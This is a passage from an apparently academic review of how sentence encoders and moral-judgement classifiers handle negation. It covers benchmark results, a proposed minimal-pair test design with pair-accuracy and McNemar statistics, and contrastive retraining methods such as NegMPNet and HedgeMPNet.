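In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) applied MoralDirection to English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They machine-translated the verbs and questions and compared the scores with the online ratings that Schramowski and colleagues collected. The table gives the correlations for XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and for a separate model for each language.

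| Encoder | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, plain averaging | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R, tuned on inference data | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| One model per language, tuned on inference data | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

"Tuned" models are those trained further on natural language inference, as in Sentence-BERT. *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary study, reported a correlation of −0.15 rather than −0.30 for plain averaging in English, but neither would make a usable moral score. Plain averaging did work for a few other models, including a Chinese BERT with a correlation of 0.70, so tuning is reliable but not always necessary.

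A correlation of 0.86 is impressive for a method that uses no labelled vignettes. But it was measured on the same short phrases as before, and a method that ignores negation completely could still do well on them.

### What the film subtitles revealed

Hämmerl and colleagues tested more natural text by scoring film subtitles in English and their German or Czech counterparts. A sentence and its translation should usually get similar scores, so a large difference points to a cultural difference or a fault in a model. After filtering out bad translations, they read the 500 pairs with the largest differences in each comparison between models.

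Most of the findings were faults, and a common one was reliance on single words. The English model gave "Traitors like you!" a score of 0.19 and XLM-R gave it 0.72, probably because "like you" sounds friendly. XLM-R and the separate German model both gave the German version a negative score. XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" (pure poison) 0.65, perhaps because "Gift" looks like the English word "gift".

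Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that the models failed to capture meaning that depends on how words combine, "particularly negation". They base this on reading examples and report no count of negated sentences or error rate. The 13 scored pairs in the paper's two tables of subtitle examples contain no negation.

The selection of pairs also makes negation errors easy to miss. If a model ignores "not" in English and "nicht" in German, it gives both sentences similar wrong scores, and the pair does not reach the top 500. Only negations that the models handled differently in the two languages could appear there, so the fault may be more common than the inspection suggests.

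### Editing the questionnaire

Hämmerl and colleagues then gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about values such as fairness, loyalty and purity. People rate how relevant various considerations are and how far they agree with certain statements. Because the models only score sentences, Hämmerl and colleagues had to turn each item into a simple statement and decide whether a high score counted for or against the value. For example, a model that reflects concern about suffering should give "Someone suffered emotionally" a negative score, so they multiplied that statement's score by −1.

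They expected trouble with negation, citing Kassner and Schütze, and removed it from four statements. In each case they flipped the sign to compensate.

| Original statement, in brief | Words removed | Original sign | New sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody lacked respect for authority | "a lack of" | − | + |
| Somebody lacked loyalty | "a lack of" | − | + |
| People should not do disgusting things, even harmless ones | "not" and "even" | + | − |
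| Killing a human being can never be right | "never" | + | − |

Suppose a model's score depends only on "kill" and not on "never", so that both versions of the last statement get −0.8. In the original version, this score counts as rejecting the ban on killing, which is wrong. In the edited version, the sign is flipped and the resulting +0.8 counts as strong support for the ban, so the edit turns the error into a correct answer without any change to the model.

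Hämmerl and colleagues report that these edits made the results more coherent. This is weak evidence that negation had been causing errors, because they had decided on the edits in advance and their list of rewordings gives no scores for either version. They then reworded four more statements whose scores still had the wrong sign or seemed likely to. In one of these, which said that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do, they changed "worst" to "best".

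Flipping the sign is also not always logically sound. It works for killing, because exactly one of the two statements must be true. But "should" and "should not" are contraries, so a person can reject both, as someone who regards harmless disgusting behaviour as a private matter would. Rejecting the original statement counts against caring about purity, but once the sign is flipped, rejecting the edited version counts in favour. Hämmerl and colleagues acknowledge that the edits, which they describe as a type of prompt engineering, may have changed what the statements imply.

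Even after the edits, no model reproduced the average pattern of human answers, so negation was only part of the problem. The questionnaire includes the statement "It is better to do good than to do bad" to catch people who aren't paying attention, and the models' scores for it ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive.

A reader cannot tell from the final scores which statements had to be edited. The edits were reasonable for the study's purpose of comparing moral values across languages, but they make the scores unsuitable as evidence about how the models handle negation. They also depended on people recognising the negation and working out its effect, which the embedding had failed to do.

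### Using the score on unedited text

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) later compared moral scores from Sentence-BERT with moral norms in different countries. Schramowski and colleagues had already used MoralDirection as a filter on GPT-2, an early text generator. Before GPT-2 adds a word, the filter scores the text so far with each candidate next word added, and removes candidates that bring the score below a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the probability that a toxic prompt would produce at least one toxic continuation fell from 71 to 31 per cent.

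Nobody rewrites the sentences for a filter like this. If the score misses the "never" in "You must never hurt anyone", the filter may remove "hurt" and block a harmless sentence. The toxicity figures wouldn't show this mistake, because they measure only the toxic text that gets through.

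## How to test a moral classifier for sensitivity to negation

Overall accuracy can hide a failure on negation, just as the toxicity figures did. If 6 per cent of the vignettes in a dataset contain a negation, and a classifier gets all of these wrong but 90 per cent of the others right, its accuracy is 0.94 × 0.90, or 84.6 per cent. It would score 90 per cent if it handled negated vignettes as well as the rest, but it is impossible to tell from the lower figure alone that negation caused the difference.

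The fault would be easier to notice in ordinary prose. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) cites counts that found negation in 9 to 32 per cent of English sentences, depending on the collection. If 32 per cent of the test sentences contained negation, the same classifier would score only 61 per cent. Collections of moral vignettes can contain far fewer negations, as the scenarios by Clifford and colleagues do.

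Reporting accuracy separately for the negated vignettes helps, but it can still mislead. If most of them describe good acts left undone, a classifier that labels every sentence containing "not" as bad will score well. To catch this, a tester has to compare the classifier's output for each negated sentence with its output for the affirmative counterpart.

### Minimal pairs, contrast sets and functional tests

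A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, which here is negation. A contrast set, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a group of test items made by slightly editing an existing one, usually so that the correct label changes. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an example from ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios with moral labels. Its harder justice questions come in groups of four nearly identical scenarios, two reasonable and two unreasonable.

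A functional test checks one stated ability with items written for that purpose. The idea comes from software engineering, and Ribeiro and colleagues adapted it to language in their 2020 CheckList framework. A functional test for negation can consist of many minimal pairs.

A pair of sentences should count as correct only when the classifier labels both correctly, because scoring them separately is too generous. When negation reverses the label, as with serving a customer and not serving one, a classifier that ignores "not" gives both sentences the same label and always gets exactly one right. It scores 50 per cent by sentence but 0 per cent by pair. Random guessing between two labels also averages 50 per cent by sentence, but 25 per cent by pair.

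The two scores are related by a simple formula. If a is the accuracy by sentence, B the share of pairs with both labels right and N the share with both wrong, then

B − N = 2a − 1

A classifier that labels 75 per cent of sentences correctly may get both sentences right in anywhere from 50 per cent of pairs (if it never gets both wrong) to 75 per cent (if it gets both wrong in the other 25 per cent). Gains in sentence accuracy and pair accuracy aren't comparable. *NSFL* (2026), which presents a way to make embeddings reflect words such as "and" and "not", reports gains of 7 to 10.5 points by item and 19 to 25 points by pair on the same benchmark.

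A test also needs pairs in which adding "not" should leave the label unchanged. A classifier that ignores "not" isn't penalized on these pairs, but one that reverses its label at every "not" gets all of them wrong.

### A test on hate speech

The existing test closest to what a moral classifier needs is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 29 functional tests for programs that detect hate speech. One contains hateful sentences made by negating something positive, such as saying that a group's lives "do not matter". Another contains harmless sentences made by negating something hateful, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers on both tests and on plain positive statements about the same groups.

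| Classifier | Negated positive (hateful) | Negated hateful (harmless) | Plain positive (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on a first set of tweets | 85.0% | 12.8% | 21.7% |
| BERT trained on a second set of tweets | 60.7% | 12.0% | 52.9% |
| Perspective, a Google service | 96.4% | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| SiftNinja, a commercial service | 2.9% | 96.2% | 100.0% |

Perspective labelled almost all of the negated sentences hateful and SiftNinja almost none, yet each got about half of them right when the first two columns are combined.

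The last column is needed to interpret the first. The first BERT classifier scored 85 per cent on negated positive statements, but it also labelled 78 per cent of the plain positive statements hateful, so it may have responded to the mention of a group rather than to the word "not". The comparison is rough because the plain statements are not exact counterparts of the negated ones.

These classifiers date from 2020 and early 2021, so their scores are of historical interest, but the way Röttger and colleagues checked their labels is still worth copying. Five annotators judged each sentence, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4 per cent of cases. The team dropped the 22 sentences without that agreement, along with every other sentence built from the same templates. They also note that a good score shows only that a classifier lacks the weakness tested, and that a bad score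 is only indirect evidence of the cause.

### Tests on moral text

Existing tests on moral text either mix negation with other edits or negate the wrong thing. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 200 pairs made by editing ETHICS scenarios. The edit changes the label in half of the pairs, which is the balance a negation test needs. But the edits include negations, changes to who does what, and added context, so a drop in the overall score can't be attributed to negation.

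In a 2024 student project with the same problem, Fitzgerald edited items from Moral Stories, a dataset of short narratives about everyday conduct, and tested classifiers trained on that dataset. When edits of as few as three to five words changed the correct label, accuracy fell from 99.8 per cent to as little as 51 per cent. The project's summary describes these as changes to a situation's descriptive content and doesn't single out negation.

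The meaning of the 51 per cent score also depends on which items it covers. If it covers only the edited items, the classifier responded correctly to about half of the edits, since ignoring them all would have given a score near zero. If it also covers the originals, the classifier responded correctly to almost none. The summary is unclear on this point, and scoring by pair would have removed the doubt.

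A negated version of the moral scenarios in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, shows how automatic negation can go wrong. The original questions ask in which of two scenarios the narrator does something clearly wrong. In a published sample of five, a language model negated three questions by replacing "morally wrong" with "morally right", which is a contrary of "morally wrong" but not its negation. It negated a fourth by adding "not" to the question. It negated the conduct only in the fifth, as in "I did not pocket a rare coin". The other four test whether a model reads the question correctly, which has little to do with judging omissions.

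### Tests on search and on factual sentences

Tests of search engines usually measure how high the relevant documents rank, but *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) scores by pair. It contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ in a negation. For each pair, paid workers wrote two queries, each answered by only one of the passages. A program gets the pair right only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. The workers could not use a word that occurs in only one passage, because a program could then succeed by matching words.

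Weller and colleagues adopted this scoring after noticing that programs tended to prefer the same passage for both queries. In 2023, every program that compared one embedding of the query with one embedding of the passage scored below 12 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Two years later, van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the test with newer models:

| Program | How it ranks the passages | Pairs right |
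|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | Compares separate embeddings | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Compares separate embeddings | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Reads query and passage together | 65.2% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | Reads the query and both passages, with reasoning | 77.3% |

Of these embedding models, only GritLM-7B did better than guessing. These figures measure similarity between embeddings, so they don't show how well a classifier trained on the same embeddings would do.

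The usual comparison with human performance relies on a very small sample. Weller and colleagues put human accuracy at 100 per cent because three annotators made no mistakes on ten pairs, but that result is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 74 per cent, which is below o3-mini's score.

van den Elsen and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to moral tests too. Without a matching test on text that contains no negation, nobody can tell whether a program fails because of the negation or because the passages are hard for it in general.

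*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) describes a test that added negated documents to six existing collections and measured what share of a query's subtopics the first 20 results covered. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model, the share fell by 7 to 25 percentage points. It also fell by 5 to 23 points with BM25, a keyword method that uses no embeddings. This comparison matters because it shows that most of the drop may have nothing to do with how embeddings represent negation.

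*Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can distinguish real negations of factual sentences from sentences that only resemble them. The model must pick the negation of a sentence from four options. The correct option reverses the truth of the main clause. Another is a paraphrase. The third negates only a subordinate part, as when "The man who owns the car is my neighbor" becomes "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor". The fourth contradicts the original without being its negation, as "born in Italy" contradicts "born in France".

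The third kind matters most for moral vignettes, because "someone who isn't dressed up to par" has the same structure. A program that only detects "not" can't tell such a sentence from one that negates the main act. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) had earlier introduced a test suite for negation below the clause level, with each item labelled by type so that others could break down the errors.

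### Making sure the pairs are sound

People have to check each pair before using it to test a classifier, because even a carefully written pair can fail to show the intended difference. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) provide a good model in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, some by another standard such as etiquette or prudence, and some only in how good a thing or situation is.

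Five annotators rated 242 pairs without being told which type each was meant to be, or even that there were types. Liga and colleagues had fixed the rule for keeping a pair before they collected any ratings:

- At least four annotators had to choose the intended version as the better one.
- At least four had to see the intended kind of standard: moral, some other norm, or none.
- On a scale from 0 to 3, the median rating for how far the difference was a moral matter had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the others.

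The rule kept 227 pairs, including 80 of the 89 moral ones. In the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version was better (0.977 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) but less well on the kind of standard (0.738).

None of these pairs tests negation itself, and a negation test can't adopt the first condition unchanged. Leaving an insult unsaid may be neutral, and requiring annotators to confirm the writer's expectation would discard the items that show where negation doesn't flip the judgement. The test should instead require at least four annotators to agree with one another, whatever label they choose.

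### A complete test for moral vignettes

The following test applies several forms of negation to both good and bad acts and allows "neutral" as an answer. None of the tests described so far does all of this. It starts with 100 good acts and 100 bad ones, and each act appears in eleven versions. The design extends a pattern from CondaQA, the question-answering dataset on which NevIR is based. Tan and Blanco explain that CondaQA accompanies each passage with a paraphrase, a version in which the negation has a different scope, and a version without the negation.

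The table shows all eleven versions of the two vignettes that Xie and colleagues' classifier got wrong, with small wording changes where a version requires them. The verdicts are what people would probably say. In an actual test, the annotators' answers would replace them.

| Version | Good act: serving | Verdict | Bad act: snide comments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Affirmative | Offering service to someone who is dressed below par | Good | Voicing snide comments you have for a team member | Bad |
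| 2. Harmless extra word | Offering service to someone who is dressed well below par | Good | Voicing the snide comments you have for a team member | Bad |
| 3. "Not" | Not offering service to someone who is dressed below par | Bad | Not voicing snide comments you have for a team member | Neutral or good |
| 4. "Never" | Never offering service to someone who is dressed below par | Bad | Never voicing snide comments you have for a team member | Neutral or good |
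| 5. Prefix | Being unwilling to offer service to someone who is dressed below par | Bad | Being unwilling to voice snide comments you have for a team member | Neutral or good |
| 6. Negative verb | Refusing to offer service to someone who is dressed below par | Bad | Holding back snide comments you have for a team member | Good |
| 7. Two negations that cancel | Not failing to offer service to someone who is dressed below par | Good | Not holding back snide comments you have for a team member | Bad |
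| 8. Negation outside the act | Offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par | Good | Voicing snide comments you have for a team member who isn't present | Bad |
| 9. One negation on the act, one outside | Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par | Bad | Not voicing snide comments you have for a team member who isn't present | Neutral or good |
| 10. New words, act done | Attending to a customer in shabby clothes | Good | Letting a colleague hear your mockery | Bad |
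| 11. New words, act not done | Turning away a customer in shabby clothes | Bad | Sparing a colleague your mockery | Neutral or good |

Versions 9 and 6 are the original vignettes about serving and the snide comments, respectively. Version 7 uses "failing" because "not refusing" would leave unclear whether the customer was served.

Versions 2, 10 and 11 control for wording, which strongly affects embeddings. Versions 2 and 3 each add one word to the affirmative sentence ("not" in version 3), so each shares nine of its ten words with that sentence. Versions 10 and 11 share no content words with it. A tester can therefore compare version 2 with 3, and 10 with 11, without differences in word overlap affecting the results.

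Comparing annotators' ratings of versions 3 and 6 of the snide comments also shows what they give credit for. If they give version 6 more credit, they are crediting the effort of holding back, but if they give both the same credit, they are treating the temptation alone as enough.

Annotators should judge each sentence on its own as good, neutral or bad, and no annotator should see two versions of the same act, because comparing them could exaggerate the difference. With five judgements per sentence, the 2,200 sentences need 11,000 judgements, or 200 from each of 55 people. The tester should report how many sentences the agreement rule removes from each version. It will probably remove more sentences about restraint than about refusals, and the remaining sentences will then be easier to judge than typical ones.

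Many classifiers have no neutral label. For the ten Chadwick categories, one solution is to add up the probabilities of the five positive categories and check whether the sum rises or falls. Adding "not" should lower the sum for serving and raise it for the snide comments, even if the correct label for not making snide comments is neutral. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* defines two measures that suit such scores: whether the gap between the better and worse versions shrinks, and whether their order reverses.

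### Which figures to report

The results should start with pair accuracy for versions 1 and 3, given separately for good and bad acts. Random guessing gets one pair in four right with two labels and one in nine with three. A result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way with 100 pairs, and about 31 points with ten.

Pair accuracy can't exceed accuracy on the affirmative sentences, however well a classifier handles negation. A classifier like Xie and colleagues', which was right about half the time, would therefore look poor in any case. Yoon and colleagues avoid this in their test of language models by counting only questions that a model answered correctly in the original form, and then measuring how often its answer changes under negation. For good acts in the moral test, the corresponding figure is

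flip rate = (affirmative version right and label changes with "not") / (affirmative version right)

The flip rate needs a baseline, because labels also change for trivial reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that superficial edits changed 7.5 per cent of language models' moral verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 per cent that changed when the same question was repeated. Version 2 provides this baseline. Logistic regression on frozen embeddings gives the same text the same label every time, so the tester should also retrain it on different samples of vignettes to see how much its labels vary.

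A test should report errors separately for each negation cue, because an average would hide differences between cues. Yoon and colleagues wrote every negated question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", none of which is a prefix. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether identical content was negated with a prefix or with "not".

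To check that a difference isn't due to chance, a tester can use McNemar's test, which Thomas and colleagues use to compare prompts. It suits paired data because it ignores acts on which the classifier does equally well or badly in both versions. Let b be the number of acts that the classifier gets right in version 2 and wrong in version 3, and c the number for which the reverse is true. The test statistic is

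χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if "not" made no difference to accuracy. If b is 30 and c is 10, the statistic is 400/40 = 10, which is strong evidence that "not" causes errors. The tester should run this separately for good and bad acts, since a classifier that calls every negated sentence bad could gain on one group what it loses on the other. Testing several cues also calls for a stricter threshold, because one of them may pass the usual one by luck.

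### What the pattern of errors reveals

Different ways of mishandling negation produce different labels. The next table shows the label that each of four faulty strategies would give to five of the sentences, assuming the classifier judges the affirmative versions correctly.

| Strategy | Not offering service | Not voicing snide comments | Offering service, "isn't" | Not failing to offer service | Not offering service, "isn't" |
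|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every cue | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Answer "bad" if there is any cue | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Reverse once if there is any cue | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Reverse once for every cue | Bad | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Correct verdict | Bad | Neutral or good | Good | Good | Bad |

Each of the four faulty strategies produces a different row of labels, but no single sentence distinguishes all four. The sentences about service that contain neither "isn't" nor "failing" are the least informative, because three of the four strategies label them correctly.

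Results that match the second strategy suggest either that the embedding stores the act and the negation without combining them, or that nearly all the negated vignettes in the training data describe good acts left undone. The tester should count these vignettes before attributing the errors to the encoder. If the classifier handles "not" but fails on "unwilling" or "holding back", this suggests that it has seen too few examples of the rarer cues, or that the encoder doesn't treat them as negations. If version 2 causes as many errors as version 3, the classifier is unstable in general and negation is not the main problem.

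The first strategy is the hardest to trace to a cause because it can result from missing information, information that is present but not combined, or too few training examples. Distinguishing these causes still requires a probe and a series of increasingly large training sets.

The first and fourth strategies both produce the label "charitable", which Xie and colleagues' classifier gave the original vignette about service, but they give different labels to "Offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par". A classifier that ignores negation cues would label this charitable, and one that reverses its label at every cue would label it uncharitable.

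## Training the encoder to represent negation

If an encoder barely records a "not", or records it without combining it with the act, the most direct remedy is to train it further on sentences and their negations, then freeze it again. Researchers have tried this several times since 2023, almost always on general text such as reviews, photo captions and encyclopaedia articles. Their encoders became much better at telling a sentence from its negation but worse at search, though the loss in search may matter little for moral judgement.

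### How contrastive training treats a negation

Most of this work uses contrastive training on triples. A triple consists of a reference sentence, called the anchor, a positive that should end up close to it, and a negative that should end up far away. With q, p⁺ and p⁻ as the embeddings of the three sentences, the loss for one anchor is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, p⁻)/τ) ) ]

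The sum covers all the negatives for that anchor. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss. The temperature τ sets how much more similar to the anchor the positive must be than the negatives for the loss to be close to zero. Truong and colleagues give the formula without τ, which is the same as setting τ to 1.

Here is a moral triple of the kind they use:

- Anchor: "She returned the wallet she found."
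- Positive, a hedged form: "She probably returned the wallet she found."
- Negative: "She did not return the wallet she found."

Suppose the hedged form has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the anchor, and τ is 0.1. The loss then depends on which sentence is the negative and how close it is to the anchor. The cosines below are invented.

| Negative | Cosine with the anchor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated sentence, such as "The train left at noon" | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
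| The negation, before training | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| The negation, after training | 0.40 | 0.007 |

An unrelated sentence used as a negative example produces almost no loss, so the encoder learns almost nothing from it. A negation of the anchor is a hard negative because it shares nearly all the anchor's words and produces a large loss.

The loss requires a negation to be far from the anchor, but it doesn't specify in which direction or take moral verdicts into account. An encoder could satisfy it without helping a linear classifier. In the earlier worked example, where polarity accounts for a share s of an embedding's squared length, the cosine between a sentence and its negation is 1 − 2s. Raising s from 4 to 30 per cent lowers the cosine from 0.92 to 0.40. But if the encoder does this by adding one fixed component to every affirmative sentence and subtracting it from every negated one, it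 still stores the act and the negation separately, so logistic regression still could not reverse the verdict on both good and bad acts.

### From a rule-based tool to HedgeTriple

Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, wanted a better way to score machine-written text, because existing scores hardly fell when a "not" reversed the meaning. They wrote a rule-based program that negates English sentences. It adds a form of "do" and "not" before the main verb, so "I enjoyed it so much" becomes "I did not enjoy it so much". If the sentence has an auxiliary such as "will", the program negates that instead, and if the sentence is already negated, it removes the negation. They report that the program fails on sentences that don't have the structure it expects. Many moral vignettes, such as "Holding back snide comments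 you have for a team member", lack a finite main verb, so the program would probably mishandle them.

Of about 17,000 negated pairs, the program supplied only 2,110, all from online reviews. Most of the others, 14,970 pairs, came from an existing collection of Wikipedia claims and their refutations, which often use an antonym instead of "not". Anschütz and colleagues discarded pairs that shared too few words, then used a language model to paraphrase each original sentence as the positive example. They trained all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used sentence encoder (MPNet from here on), on this data and some rated machine translations, and called the result NegMPNet.

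On a test of how strongly a similarity score responds to damaged translations, sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 and sensitivity to antonyms rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Anschütz and colleagues take the second gain as a sign that the encoder learned to do more than detect the word "not". But the Wikipedia pairs contain antonyms, so the encoder may have learned about them from those examples. When they trained a companion scoring model without the Wikipedia pairs, its sensitivity to antonyms fell from 0.38 to 0.10.

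Two years later, Truong and colleagues aimed for more varied negations. They took 50,000 sentences from collections of captions, encyclopaedia text and inference data, and asked GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, to rewrite each one in six ways. Four rewrites each used a different type of negation: verbal, absolute, affixal or lexical. The other two added a hedge, either a single word such as "reportedly" or a phrase such as "not entirely clear". After removing rewrites that strayed too far from the original, they had 31,000 anchors. Pairing each of the four negations with each of the two hedges gives eight triples per anchor, or 248,000 in all. They named the dataset HedgeTriple and the encoder trained on it HedgeMPNet.

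Using hedges as positives also avoids the confusion of meaning with wording that Frias found in tests of cosine similarity, because a hedge and a negation both leave most of the anchor's wording unchanged. Most of the 45 hedging phrases contain "not" or "cannot", so an encoder that pushed away every sentence with a "not" would often push away a positive.

The data have flaws, though. The single-word hedges include "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible". "It is impossible that she returned the wallet" is a denial, yet a triple built on that cue would pull it towards "She returned the wallet". The instructions to GPT-3.5 illustrate affixal negation with "The non-flying plane is not in the clouds and blue sky", which also contains a plain "not".

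### Gains on negation, losses in search

The next table compares the two retrained encoders with MPNet, using figures from Truong and colleagues. The first two rows, NevIR and ExcluIR, test search with negation. NevIR scores by pair, and ExcluIR uses queries that exclude something, such as a request for an actor's other films. The remaining rows come from MTEB, a large collection of general tests for encoders. Higher scores are better in every row.

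| Test | MPNet | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance: 25) | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR (chance: 50) | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| Classification | 65.1 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| Similarity ratings | 80.3 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| Clustering | 43.7 | 38.5 | 36.9 |
| Retrieval | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| MTEB average, 56 datasets | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

HedgeMPNet improves greatly on NevIR, which puts this fairly small encoder level with GritLM-7B, which scored 39.0 in the retest by van den Elsen and colleagues. HedgeMPNet still gets about six pairs in ten wrong. NevIR also can't show whether the encoder combines "not" with what it negates, because an encoder can do well by matching a negated query with a negated passage. NegMPNet scored below chance on ExcluIR and far below its base model, which shows that training on one kind of negation can make an encoder worse at a closely related task.

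Truong and colleagues attribute HedgeMPNet's advantage over NegMPNet to the variety of its training data. That is plausible, but HedgeMPNet also had about three times as many training items and used a different kind of positive example. Scores on negation had already risen with only 10,000 triples, while general performance declined as the training set grew. Truong and colleagues judged about 150,000 triples the best compromise.

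The fall in the MTEB average from 58.8 to 57.1 understates the loss in performance, because the average is the mean of seven category averages. The single summarisation dataset, on which HedgeMPNet improved, therefore counts as much as all the retrieval datasets together. Anschütz and colleagues averaged NegMPNet's results in the same way, over 60 datasets, and found a drop of 1.6 points. If each dataset counts equally, the drop is about 2.8 points.

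Training on the hedges and negations separately showed that the negations caused the drop in retrieval scores. On a smaller set of retrieval tests, MPNet scored 48.5 before this training. Training with negations but no hedges reduced the score to 30.9, while training on hedges without the new negations gave 48.8. Using both gave 34.6, so adding hedges recovered little of the loss.

### Why a classifier can gain when a search engine loses

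A search engine ranks passages by cosine similarity, and a relevant passage often has the opposite polarity to the query. Someone who searches for "taking ibuprofen after drinking" should find a page that warns "do not take ibuprofen after drinking". Suppose the topical parts of the query and this page have a cosine of 0.8, while those of the query and an affirmative page about gardening have a cosine of 0.1. Under the formula from the worked example, the full cosines are:

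| Share of polarity in the embedding | Ibuprofen page, negated | Gardening page, affirmative |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Once polarity takes up 30 per cent of the squared length, the gardening page ranks first.

NegMPNet's results on individual datasets partly fit this account. Its score fell from 46.5 to 19.5 on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to a text, and from 65.6 to 30.8 on SciFact, where a relevant abstract may refute the claim in the query. But it also fell from 50.0 to 26.9 on a set of financial questions, which don't particularly involve disagreement. The encoder evidently lost some general ability as well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it often happens when a model trains on a narrow new task.

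For its classification tests, MTEB fits logistic regression to frozen embeddings, as Xie and colleagues did. The weights are learned separately for each task, so a strong polarity signal can get little weight when the task is sorting texts by topic and more when it is sorting them by sentiment. A stronger signal is also easier to find with few training examples. NegMPNet's accuracy at telling positive from negative Amazon reviews rose from 67.1 to 86.1 per cent, and Truong and colleagues also report large gains on sentiment datasets.

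This is encouraging for moral classifiers, which have few labelled vignettes and don't need to search. They do need to recognise which trait a behaviour displays. The drop in clustering suggests that sentences on the same subject no longer lie as close together, but the embeddings still seem to contain information about the subject. On Banking77, which tests sorting bank customers' questions by what the customer wants, NegMPNet's accuracy rose from 81.9 to 84.2 per cent.

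The gains in classification are not uniform. NegMPNet scored slightly lower than MPNet on film reviews (68.4 against 70.7 per cent). HedgeMPNet's advantage was only 1.7 points on the smaller set of classification tests that Truong and colleagues used for their later comparisons. Neither paper reports accuracy on negated reviews separately. Training that moves "superb" away from "dreadful" would raise these scores even if the encoder handled "not superb" no better than before.

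### Is the loss in retrieval unavoidable?

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* that the conflict is inherent in comparing single embeddings by cosine similarity. They trained four encoders on 100,000 triples from a question-answering dataset, then trained fresh copies on a mixture in which 19 per cent of the triples had a hard negative that changed a negation, swapped roles (as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog") or reversed a spatial relation.

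Every encoder became worse at searching collections that it had not trained on. Average ranking quality fell by 8 to 9 per cent for the three small encoders and by 40 per cent for the fourth, GTE-ModernBERT-base. However, cosine similarity became considerably better at distinguishing a sentence from its negation and from its spatial reversal. The results for swapped roles were less clear.

Their explanation has three steps.

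1. A search engine needs texts that share important content to lie close together.
2. Under cosine similarity, the best way to keep a phrase close to each of its parts is to place it near the sum of their embeddings. They take this from a 2025 analysis of image-search models by Kang and colleagues.
3. A sum is the same in any order, so it doesn't record who did what to whom or which part a "not" applies to. Recording such things means moving embeddings away from the sum, which makes grouping by content less reliable.

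The second step is the weak point, because the proof concerns an idealised image-search model and Ralev and colleagues adapt it to text only informally. If a shortage of room in the embedding were the only cause, one would also expect GTE-ModernBERT-base to lose the least, since it has 768 coordinates, twice as many as the other three encoders, but it lost the most. The training may also have contributed. In the special triples the positive was an exact copy of the anchor, so they taught the encoder to push sentences apart without teaching it which differently worded sentences belong together.

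Even if the argument is right, it applies only to decisions that depend on one cosine. As a remedy, Ralev and colleagues propose finding candidates by cosine and then checking them with a second model that compares the two texts token by token. A moral classifier already decides with trained weights, so the argument does not apply to it. However, if the encoder places sentences near the sum of their parts, the classifier has a related limit, because a weighted sum cannot undo that placement.

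### Stretching coordinates instead of retraining

Cao's method, proposed in April 2025, avoids forgetting because it leaves the encoder unchanged. It is an adapter, a small add-on for "universal" text embeddings, which one encoder supplies for many tasks. This is the same reweighting of coordinates that raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59 to 74 per cent on a test of negations and antonyms. Cao learned the weights from triples of a text, a paraphrase and a negation, and also reports gains on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity.

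In the worked example with a cosine of 0.92, suppose that one coordinate alone records polarity. Tripling it changes the cosine between the sentence and its negation to

(0.96 − 9 × 0.04) / (0.96 + 9 × 0.04) = 0.60 / 1.32 ≈ 0.45

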